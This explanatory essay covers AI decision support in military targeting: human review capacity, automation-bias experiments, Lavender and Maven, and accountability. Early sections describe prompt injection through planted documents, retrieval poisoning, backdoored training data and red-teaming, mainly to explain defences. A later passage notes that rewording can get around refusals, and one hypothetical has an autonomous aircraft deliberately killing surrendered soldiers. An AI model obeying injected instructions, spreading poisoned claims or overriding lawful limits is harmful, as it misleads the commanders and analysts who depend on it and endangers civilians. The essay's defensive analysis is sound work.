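A language model processes instructions and evidence as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. An enemy can exploit this by putting an instruction in a document that the staff are likely to collect, such as a web page or a file on a captured phone. Security researchers call this **prompt injection**. An analyst who reads "disregard reports about this bridge" will be suspicious, but a model that summarises 500 documents might follow the instruction and leave the bridge out.

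False evidence can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions. Many systems search a document store for passages relevant to a question and give them to the model, so an enemy can plant documents written to match a question the staff will probably ask. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* summarises research in which five planted documents per question misled such a system more than 90% of the time. The attacker has to get the documents into the store and anticipate the question, but questions such as "Where are the launchers in this district?" are not hard to anticipate.

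An answer affected by tampering may look normal to an operator, with links to real files. One sign of tampering is that the answer depends on a few documents from a single new source. Removing one document at a time won't reveal this if five make the same claim, because the other four will still support it. The staff should remove all the documents from one source and ask again. With 40 targets and six groups of sources, that means 240 extra answers, which software can produce while the analysts do other work.

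Restricting the model to approved sources blocks many planted documents, but it also excludes new witnesses, including residents who report that a building has become a school. Filters that search for hidden instructions help against known phrasings but miss others. The most dependable protection is to limit what the model can do. If it can't edit target records, change the no-strike list or send orders, a successful injection produces bad advice that a person can still reject. The drawback is that people must carry out those steps themselves.

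### DARPA's tests under battlefield conditions

Researchers carried out most published attacks under controlled conditions, often with full knowledge of the model. According to DARPA's *SABER*, a programme page from the Pentagon's research agency, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Attacks may fail in dust and smoke, or an enemy may combine several weak ones into a more damaging attack than any tried in a laboratory.

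SABER is meant to reduce that uncertainty by building a **red team**, a group that imitates an enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with four stages and repeated exercises against autonomous ground and air vehicles. The testers will get different amounts of information about each system so that DARPA can measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They must also consider several sensors together, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras.

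This is a better design than attacking one camera in a laboratory. But proposals were due only in May 2025, and DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The programme tests vehicles and drones, not headquarters software, so even good results would not show whether someone could mislead Maven with a planted document or an altered satellite feed.

### What a credible security claim must state

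Calling a model "resistant to adversarial attack" is as uninformative as calling it "90% accurate". The security section of the sample model card is not much better. It lists security classifications, the networks on which the model may run and whether the enemy has captured a device, but it does not list any attacks that testers tried on the model.

A claim for the launcher classifier might read as follows, with invented details:

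| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | An enemy has captured a drone with the model on it and can experiment for a month with nets, paint and decoys. It cannot alter the training data or updates. |
| Tests run | An independent team with a copy of the model tried to hide 59 launchers in separate winter farmland scenes. The model had found all 59 uncovered, and it found them again. The team also tried random patterns and 40 decoys, of which the model flagged 31 as launchers. |
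| Not tested | Thermal cameras, poisoned training data, false position signals, and any version after 4.2. |
| Fallback | The duty officer can withdraw the launcher label at once. Analysts then search the video by hand, and the force plans for a fifth of its usual number of new targets. |

The 59 failures put the success rate of those methods below 5%, with 95% confidence. That limit does not apply to methods the team did not think of. The claim also shows that the model resists hiding far better than decoys, a difference that a single "robustness score" would have concealed.

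Attacks may also fail because the attacker is weak. Shrestha and colleagues at first fooled one model only 0.5% of the time, about as often as an ordinary decal did, so the model looked immune. After they corrected a fault in their own method, the rate rose to 5.9%. A report should therefore show that the same team, using the same tools, succeeded against some other model, and state how much time the team had.

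The list of what nobody tested will often be long, and a supplier may fear that sharing it will help the enemy or lose the contract. The risk of helping the enemy justifies classifying the list, but not withholding it from the commander who has to rely on the system.

The fallback needs the most practical detail because staff will have to act on suspicion long before they have proof. They should save the logs and the suspect files before anyone reinstalls the software. They should then recheck every target that the suspect component contributed to, starting with those that a commander has approved but that have not yet been attacked.

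Returning to the previous model works only if that model predates the tampering. If the training data was poisoned a year ago, the last three versions may all contain the same backdoor, and the safe choice may be a model from another supplier or no model at all. The staff should rehearse working without a model during an exercise, at night and without warning, to find out how many targets they can handle.

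## Deciding how much human checking each target gets

Even a system that passes its security tests can find targets faster than people can check them. Pfaff and colleagues describe the queue that forms when satellites scan the area around an enemy base and a classifier searches the images in seconds, leaving analysts to check thousands of possible targets one at a time. A launcher near the end of the queue may drive off before anyone looks at it. If no more analysts are available, the commander has to attack fewer targets or check some of them less closely than others.

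### A knob for risk tolerance

Pfaff and colleagues propose checking some targets less closely. The commander turns a knob to set a risk tolerance anywhere between low and high, and the classifier supplies a confidence score for each target. A fuzzy-logic controller, a program that applies rules written in words such as "low" and "high", uses both to set how much people will be involved.

| Human involvement | What people check |
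|---|---|
| Maximum | People lead every stage. Software may help, but a person must verify its output before the target moves on. |
| Moderate | Software moves the target on if it meets strict limits, such as confidence above 95% and a chance of unintended harm below 5%. Otherwise a person inspects the output. |
| Minimum | Software handles every stage up to the final decision. |

At all three levels, an officer reviews the information and makes the final decision to attack.

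Confidence and tolerance can each be low, moderate or high, so the controller needs nine rules. Pfaff and colleagues give the rules for the two extremes, with maximum human involvement when both are low and minimum involvement when both are high. The table below adds seven illustrative rules to those two.

| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low confidence** | Maximum | Maximum | Moderate |
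| **Moderate confidence** | Maximum | Moderate | Minimum |
| **High confidence** | Moderate | Minimum | Minimum |

In fuzzy logic, a score can belong to two levels at once. A confidence score of 85% might count as 80% "high" and 20% "moderate", so a tiny change in the score does not flip it from one level to the other. The controller applies every rule that fits and averages the results, weighting each by how well its rule fits.

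### The same launcher on a plain and in a city

Suppose the classifier reports a rocket launcher on an open plain with 85% confidence. An enemy brigade is attacking, and the commander has set the tolerance to high. The rules for high and moderate confidence both apply, and both give minimum human involvement in the right-hand column. The launcher report goes straight to the officer who authorises attacks.

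Now put the same launcher, with the same score, in a city street, where the commander has set the tolerance to low. The rule for high confidence gives moderate involvement, with a weight of 0.8, and the rule for moderate confidence gives maximum involvement, with a weight of 0.2. If minimum, moderate and maximum count as 1, 2 and 3, the average is:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2

The nearest level is moderate. Because 85% is below the 95% limit, an analyst has to inspect the label. If the software puts the chance of unintended harm above 5%, as it probably would among blocks of flats, someone has to inspect that estimate too.

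This sensibly directs scarce attention to the places where a mistake would kill the most civilians. It also makes the commander choose a level of risk before the targets arrive, and the staff can record that choice. But Pfaff and colleagues expect the knob to stay in one position for some time. If the launcher drives from the plain into a village, the setting for the plain still applies until somebody turns the knob. They would allow further inputs, including the likelihood of harm to civilians, and this example suggests that the controller should have that one from the start.

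### Where the control fails

The controller reduces checking when confidence is high, so it fails if the scores are poorly calibrated. In the earlier calibration table, 69 of the 300 labels with scores of 90% or more were wrong. With the controller set to high tolerance, all 69 would have reached the authorising officer without further checking. Many of the overconfident Air Force tool's mistakes would also have got through. An enemy can exploit the same weakness with a convincing decoy, because fewer people will examine a target with a high confidence score.

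Pfaff and colleagues argue that the controller also counters automation bias, because it shows people when the machine is uncertain. That should help with low scores, but high scores may make the bias worse. An officer who knows that analysts have examined the doubtful targets has less reason to question the rest, even though nobody has examined them.

A confidence score also measures only confidence in the label. The Minab school reached the target list through an outdated record, and no score for "building" or "military compound" could have shown that children now studied there. For fixed targets, the controller would need other inputs, such as the date someone last checked the building's use.

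The other difficulty is legal. "Risk tolerance" combines risks to the mission, to friendly troops and to civilians, but a commander is not equally free to accept all three. A commander may let a launcher escape, or put troops in more danger to spare a village, but may not accept, on the villagers' behalf, less verification than the law requires.

How much verification is feasible, and therefore required, depends partly on circumstances. A battery under fire may have no time for a drone pass that a staff planning next week's strikes could easily arrange. The knob can reflect such circumstances, but a feasible check is still required when the knob is set to "high". A safer design would have separate settings for the three risks and a minimum set of checks for each type of target, agreed with legal advisers. The commander could add checks but not go below the minimum.

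### Minutes per target

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 20 × 720 = 14,400 minutes a day. With 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 14.4 minutes of one person's time. With 5,000 targets a day, the capacity Katrina Manson reports for Maven, each gets 2.9 minutes.

These figures assume that reviewers spend their whole shift reviewing targets. The table shows how they change if activities such as eating, briefing the next shift and waiting for files to open take up a third of each shift, and if two people then review every target.

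| Minutes per reviewer for each target | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no breaks | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| One reviewer, a third of the shift lost | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Two reviewers, a third of the shift lost | 4.8 | 1.0 |

Targets also arrive in bursts, and only ten of the 20 reviewers are on duty at any time. If 200 targets arrive together and each takes 14.4 minutes to check, the reviewers will finish the last one almost five hours later.

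If a proper check of a target record takes half an hour, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day without breaks can check 480 records a day. Checking 1,000 a day would take 42 reviewers, and checking 5,000 would take 209. This shortage of reviewers is the best argument for checking some targets more thoroughly than others. If 4,000 of the 5,000 targets need only one minute each, the same 20 reviewers can spend 10.4 minutes on each of the other 1,000. This helps only if the controller correctly identifies the 4,000 targets that need less checking.

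Pfaff and colleagues suggest two other ways to ease the bottleneck. More officers could be authorized to approve attacks, and a busy headquarters could pass targets to another one responsible for the same area. Both would shorten the queue, but officers elsewhere may not know that a family returned to the farm last week.

Commanders can also limit the number of targets. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that organisations may rush or understaff decisions because they misunderstand what AI can do. It advises matching the speed and number of decisions to the risk. A commander can do this by dividing the minutes available for checking each day by the minutes a proper check takes, and treating the result as the day's limit. A commander who expects to lose a battle at that rate may have good reason to exceed it, but should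 then know how much the extra targets will reduce the checking.

A legal minimum could also protect review time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive click, but it is too short to compare two satellite images. The proposal also leaves out the slower work of building target lists, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover it either.

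### What a review is worth

Extra review time helps only if reviewers use it to catch mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors miss 20, while those who catch 30% miss 70.

More targets and worse reviews multiply each other's effects. If the headquarters moves from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day and shorter reviews reduce the share of errors caught from 80% to 30%, the number of mistakes the staff approve each day rises from 20 to 350, a more than 17-fold increase.

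To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that the software lacked or misread. Someone who rereads the same outdated record will probably agree with it, whether the review takes two minutes or 20. An independent review therefore means going back to the images, looking for a newer source, or asking someone who knows the place.

Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If they reject 5% of the 900 correct ones, 45 real targets escape. A headquarters that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will reward them for rejecting recommendations, so it should measure both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

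### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers have tested how often people give up a correct judgement because a machine disagrees. In the largest of the military experiments described here, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, people had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

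People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Reliance on AI thus seems to rise with a little knowledge and fall with more. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the result for the best-informed probably rests on a small group.

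*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the AI's advice was correct, which were about half the total. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

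Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, who did barely better than chance and so had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years later than the public did, and were not reviewing hundreds of targets on a night shift.

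The same experiment probably greatly overstates how often people reject good advice, which makes this error look far more common than following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The percentages for cadets come from 516 trials, close to the 524 that the design should produce if every easy round with AI advice counts (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected the advice.

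But distrusting a system can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

A third experiment found much heavier reliance on AI. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed 135 people rapid series of eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and people had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

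When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. They were somewhat less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting procedures, so 58.3% is not an estimate of how often officers would reverse an identification.

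The difference between 8.3% and 58.3% could have several causes, since the people, tasks and machines all differed. One likely cause is that the cadets could compare the aircraft's features with a guide, while the people in the robot experiment had to remember a symbol they had seen only briefly. If so, giving reviewers the original evidence should help more than reminding them that the software makes mistakes.

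Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that also provides evidence for Pfaff's worry about very reliable systems. It found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### Lavender and "accept, accept, accept"

The most serious claims about rushed reviews in a real war concern Lavender, the Israeli system. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If that is accurate, the check could not have caught the most important error, which was marking a civilian man as a militant.

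The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* also reports the military's position that human analysts make the final decision and comply with the law of armed conflict.

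Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Post also found that Israel used AI to generate new targets after exhausting a list compiled over years. The military reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept per Hamas operative from one to 15.

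These accounts point to different faults. If officers had only 20 seconds, they needed more time and better evidence. If commanders chose to accept many doubtful identifications and many civilian deaths, reviewers with more time would still have approved the strikes, because the strikes met the commanders' standard. Both may have happened, in different units or months. Logs of review times would help settle the question, but the Israeli military has not published any.

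According to GZERO Media, the reporter Katrina Manson describes a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, then came to trust it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He could see little of why the software had flagged them. The account covers only one man's experience and does not include how many of the targets were wrong. If nearly all were right, his trust may have been justified, but he had no way to know, which is a problem even if the software was excellent.

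Such cases help explain why witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval is evidence of human judgement only if the person had the time, information and authority to say no.

### Using the saved time to protect civilians

The same software could improve reviews by doing the tedious parts. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, "in a perfect world", people could leave technical details to AI and spend more time on matters such as complying with the law of war.

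Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches a chosen distance around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The search always includes the American no-strike list, and users can add other data. Another Palantir tool uses AI to look for signs of civilians in sources such as aid workers' reports, videos and social media posts, and a person then confirms or rejects what it finds. Staff could not read all that material themselves at the speed of a modern campaign.

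What the tools find depends on how people set them up. A user who chooses a small search radius may miss the clinic across the road. Phone locations can show that people are in a building, but an area with no phones on the map may only mean that the network is down. A result of "no civilians found" should therefore list the sources searched and their dates.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a charity that works to reduce civilian deaths, told the magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record. But she also sees a tension between AI's speed and the time needed to understand who lives near a target. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations over Afghanistan, values the tools but doubts they would suit a war with China, in which he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He argues that targets such as buried command posts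 would have few civilians nearby. That may be true of command posts, but it is less likely for ports, bridges and power stations.

Whether civilians benefit depends on how the headquarters uses the time that software saves. Suppose the software cuts the work of gathering evidence from 20 minutes per target to five. With 1,000 targets a day, that saves 250 hours daily, enough for another 15 minutes of checks on every target. If the commander instead raises the number of targets to 4,000 a day, gathering the evidence takes as long as before, and there is no extra time to look for civilians. The staff should decide how to divide the savings before the software arrives, because afterwards there will always be more targets to fill the time.

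### Making reviewers look

Reviewers of labels, like officers who consult a language model, can record their own answer before they see the software's. But this does not remove automation bias. People in all three experiments answered first, and many still changed a correct answer. Recording an answer first works better if reviewers must identify the evidence that justifies switching.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs prompt people to question the output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful screen might show the latest image beside an older one, give the date of each claim in the target record, and require a separate decision for every target. It should not have a button that accepts a whole page at once. These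 steps slow people down, so a staff should test whether they help people catch more errors.

CSET warns that the justifications language models invent can make users more likely to accept errors. A reviewer should therefore see the evidence itself, with links to the original images and reports, instead of a fluent paragraph about it. The screen should give equal space to evidence against the recommendation, such as a playground in a newer photograph.

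A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two people work separately. If their mistakes are unrelated and each catches 80% of errors, only 4 out of 100 errors remain, compared with 20 after one review. If each catches 30%, 49 remain. In practice, both may miss the same errors, particularly if they read the same record, and the gain will be smaller. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because they may agree with it only to be polite.

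Giving each target a second reviewer without adding staff halves the time each reviewer can spend on it. Suppose one reviewer with 14.4 minutes catches 80% of errors, but a reviewer with 7.2 minutes catches only 55%. Two of the shorter reviews would then miss 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20% of errors, which is no better than the single longer review. None of the three experiments tested pairs of reviewers, so a headquarters would have to measure this for itself. It may make sense to reserve second reviews for targets near civilians and for records that nobody has checked recently.

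Testers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting cases with known answers in the queue. Some should be wrong recommendations, such as a bus labelled "launcher", and some should be correct ones that look doubtful. Airport security screeners are already tested in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers can no longer assume that every recommendation is right.

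At 1,000 targets a day, planting 20 errors a day would take about 2% of the reviewers' time and produce 140 results in a week. If reviewers caught 112 of them, their estimated detection rate would be 80%, give or take about seven points. That is precise enough to judge the team of 20, but not any one member, because each would have seen only seven planted errors. The software must make it impossible for a planted case to become a fire order, even if every reviewer approves it.

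### Qualifying the people who use the system

Training is the most widely supported remedy, but its content matters. Balis and O'Neill argue that commanders and operators need training and experience in how to trust a system, because closer oversight of the technology will not prevent people from misusing it. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, so a one-day introduction could make reviewers more trusting without teaching them when to doubt.

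Pfaff and colleagues describe Army plans to train people at three levels. Technicians would take certificate courses lasting less than a year, data specialists would study to master's level, and senior leaders would take a short course. This division makes sense for people who build and maintain systems. But senior leaders would also set the risk tolerance, so their course needs to include practice with poorly calibrated scores as well as a briefing on what AI can do.

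CSET recommends thorough training for everyone who operates a decision-support system, and official qualifying examinations for those whose work involves lethal operations. A written test can show that someone knows what automation bias is, but not that they can resist it. A better examination would give candidates several hours of realistic cases, with wrong recommendations among many correct ones, and score both the wrong recommendations they accept and the valid targets they reject. It should also test whether they notice missing information, since the aircraft experiments could not measure what people overlook when the software raises no alert.

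Qualified people can still work in a badly run headquarters, and CSET's other four recommendations address the organisation. Commanders should decide in advance when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a system. CSET's example is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that can fire on its own but does so only under strict conditions and by a set procedure. A targeting staff could have similar rules, such as allowing brief reviews of strikes on vehicles in open desert but never of strikes on buildings in a town.

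CSET also wants regular certification of whole units. This would catch problems that examinations of individuals miss, such as a night shift with half as many reviewers as the day shift. Certification takes time, however, and a unit may prepare for the inspection and then return to old habits. Inspectors should therefore look at ordinary logs and results from planted cases as well as a staged demonstration.

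The remaining two recommendations are to appoint a Responsible AI Officer in each unit and to document system flaws and users' mistakes. The officer would teach colleagues, report incidents to a higher authority and keep the records, much as safety officers already do after accidents. The officer could notice, for example, that a unit has approved 400 targets in a row. But the officer needs a way to report outside the unit, because the commander who depends on those approvals may also write the officer's performance review.

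## How trusting a system differs from trusting soldiers

Armies test and qualify the people who review targets because a commander has to depend on their work without redoing it. Pfaff and colleagues name three grounds for this trust in soldiers: ability, obedience to the law of armed conflict, and accountability.

For an AI system, test records can take the place of a soldier's training, tested limits can take the place of judgement, and design and supervision can take the place of respect for the law. These substitutes cover ability and obedience, but none exists for accountability, so people have to be accountable for what the system does, and there is disagreement about which people.

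### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) by arguing that trust depends on the other person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but they relied only on his habits, so he would have disappointed them rather than betrayed them if he had overslept. A sentry who falls asleep betrays the soldiers he is guarding, because they trusted him. A radio with a dead battery can't betray the soldiers who rely on it, although the person who forgot to charge it may have betrayed them.

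The difference matters to a commander because a soldier's goodwill and values carry over into situations nobody rehearsed. A soldier who cares about civilians will probably hold fire on a wedding party even if no instructor ever mentioned weddings.

*Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) applies a distinction between two kinds of trust to autonomous weapons. The first depends only on predictability and suits any artefact, while the second depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks call these thin and thick trust in the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, but they need thick trust in each other because training can't cover everything that happens in battle.

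An autonomous weapon is hard to trust in the way soldiers trust either a rifle or each other. It can behave in new ways, so its past behaviour is a weaker guide than a rifle's. It also has no human beliefs or desires from which a soldier could predict what it will do next. Roff and Danks conclude that, for near-future weapons, more autonomy means less trust.

They suggest three remedies and think an army may need all of them. A specialist could handle the weapon as a dog handler does a dog, the whole unit could train with it on low-stakes missions, and the army could change how it develops and buys such weapons so that everyone understands them. A handler would notice oddities that a newcomer would miss. But unlike a dog, the weapon can change overnight if a software update replaces the model that the handler spent a year getting to know. What the handler learns is also mostly a long record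 of behaviour, which gives thin trust a better basis but does not create thick trust.

A classifier that marks launchers for an analyst needs only thin trust, as long as someone makes sure it is used only in the conditions in which it was tested. Language models are a harder case because their fluent explanations make it easy for users to assume they have the reasons and values of a colleague.

### Test records in place of training

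An instructor can learn a lot about a recruit from a short test. A recruit who recognises tanks in 20 summer photographs will probably recognise one in snow, because people who can do the first can usually do the second. Testers cannot assume this about a classifier. Its results are good evidence only for conditions like those in the test, so it needs much more testing than a soldier does. Testers can run it on thousands of images overnight and repeat the test after every update, which would be impractical with a recruit.

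Software also differs from soldiers in that copies of it tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 lookouts each have a 5% chance of mistaking a certain bus for a launcher, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, one will be wrong and the other 19 will contradict him. If they are replaced with 20 copies of a classifier that has a 5% chance of being wrong about that kind of bus, the average number of mistakes is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 copies will report a launcher and appear to confirm each other. Real lookouts may share errors they learned from the same instructor, but they still differ more than copies do.

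Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, wants the people who use a system in combat to have the final say on whether to trust it. He proposes that Congress require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system goes into production, covering whether the system works over a poor connection, reduces mental load and fails gracefully. Laboratory tests can easily miss these qualities. But operators' confidence is a poor measure of how often a system is wrong, as the artillery targeter realised when he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept".

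Plummer also fears that if lawyers and compliance officers define trustworthy AI, money will go into making sure someone can be blamed. He is right that assigning blame doesn't win battles, but the people most exposed to a wrong label are often civilians, who have no part in an assessment made by operators.

### Tested limits in place of judgement

A soldier about to fire on a truck may notice children's clothes on a washing line and wait. A system instead comes with a list of tested limits, such as "daylight video, below 3,000 metres, no snow". A person still has to notice when conditions fall outside those limits, for example when it starts to snow.

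In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, David Danks says developers are good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but these systems are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in. He therefore wants a person to examine an autonomous weapon and its surroundings and decide whether it should start its mission, since nobody may be able to recall it later. For a classifier in a headquarters, the equivalent is a night-shift officer with the authority to switch off the launcher label.

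The software may also weaken that officer's judgement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at a US Army staff school, draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly deliberating about particular cases. They argue that officers who habitually defer to software will lose this skill even if its answers are correct, a loss they call moral deskilling. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of officers' judgement, but a staff could guard against the danger by working through some targets each week without the software.

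Fear, anger, revenge and misplaced loyalty can distort human judgement, but Pfaff and colleagues point out that they do not affect software's output. This is true of a classifier while it runs, but the officer who sets its alert threshold may be frightened or angry, and that setting will affect every label until someone changes it.

### Design and supervision in place of obedience

A law-abiding soldier follows the rules and also refuses clearly unlawful orders. Designers can build some of this rule-following into a system. For example, software can block any strike within 200 metres of a listed school, and it will apply that limit equally strictly throughout a shift. Pfaff and colleagues compare such features to an autopilot that avoids sharp turns because its designer cared about passengers' comfort. The block doesn't protect unlisted schools, and anyone with the right password can shorten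 the distance.

It is much harder to build a system that refuses unlawful orders. A program that ranks targets for a lawful attack will usually rank them for an unlawful one too. Developers can train a language model to refuse some requests, but those refusals follow the supplier's rules, and a user may get around them by rewording the request or choosing another model.

A soldier who refuses an order can also report it and testify about it. If 20 people with Maven do the work of 2,000, there are 1,980 fewer people who might object. Most of the 2,000 probably saw too little of any one target to object to it, but some would have seen enough. A force that cuts its staff this way should protect the few who remain, for instance by giving analysts a way to challenge a target outside their chain of command.

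McFarland's *Reconciling Trust and Control* observes that technologists tend to talk about trusting AI, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while lawyers talk about controlling it. Control is the better word here because the law of war places duties on people, and a commander can't meet them by showing that the software usually behaves well.

### The accountability gap as an argument

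Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no error. It may have calculated, say, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow's argument about the aircraft runs as follows:

1. A force can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
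2. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, neither its programmers nor its commander controls the choice, so it is unfair to hold them responsible for it.
3. The weapon cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

On the second premise, Sparrow grants that negligent programmers are to blame. But he thinks careful programmers are not, because they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict everything a system will do once it learns from experience. He compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after growing up and leaving home. A commander could be held responsible for the weapon, as for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks this ignores that the weapon, unlike artillery, is supposed to select its own targets.

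Sparrow defends the third premise by arguing that destroying a machine or docking its pay would punish it only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. A machine like that would have moral claims of its own, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone from risk. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to answer for what they do.

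*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this picture as incoherent. If a machine really makes decisions, it should be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the decisions belong to people. The second point works well for today's classifiers, which have no goals of their own. Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of his time were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. But he also thought a version of the problem arises when a person makes the final decision while relying on an AI system to tell friend from foe.

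Pfaff and colleagues describe a responsibility gap that can arise even if the machine has no will of its own. A system can cause unintended harm when it works as designed and the people who build and use it have good intentions. Suppose a classifier that has passed its tests labels a snow-covered vehicle beside a barn as a rocket launcher, with 91% confidence. An analyst follows the checklist and confirms the label, and the duty officer approves a strike. The vehicle is a bus, and the missile kills nine people sheltering in it, although everyone involved seems to have acted properly.

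Such a case does not by itself show that using the classifier was wrong. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. Artillery crews have always killed people by accident, so the question is whether AI makes blameless deaths more common, or makes it easier to pass off deaths that someone is to blame for as blameless.

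Pfaff and colleagues warn that if people can blame the software, they have a reason to use it more often, and the rules of war may lose their force even for humans because nobody is enforcing them. But they also warn against holding commanders responsible for every harm, whatever they intended or did, because commanders would then avoid systems that might have protected their troops or civilians.

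### Who could answer, and what they must have known

Four replies to the argument identify someone who could answer for the bus. Each depends on different knowledge.

| Who answers | What they must have known | A fact that would settle it for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| A commander, for subordinates' crimes | That subordinates were committing crimes or about to, or enough that the commander should have known | Analysts were knowingly passing civilian vehicles as launchers |
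| Whoever decided to rely on the system | Its limits for this task, or that nobody had tested it for the task | No test had included buses in snow |
| The developer or supplier | A danger that the buyer did not know about | The supplier's own trials had turned snowy buses into launchers |
| The state | Nothing that any one person knew, but what its forces could feasibly have found out | A drone was free to take a second look |

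Command responsibility is the oldest of these. Pfaff and colleagues recount that the judges at the Nuremberg trials held that an army commander could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that had reached headquarters. Failing to demand complete information was itself a dereliction of duty, and a commander could not use it as an excuse. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known about crimes by forces under their effective control and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court.

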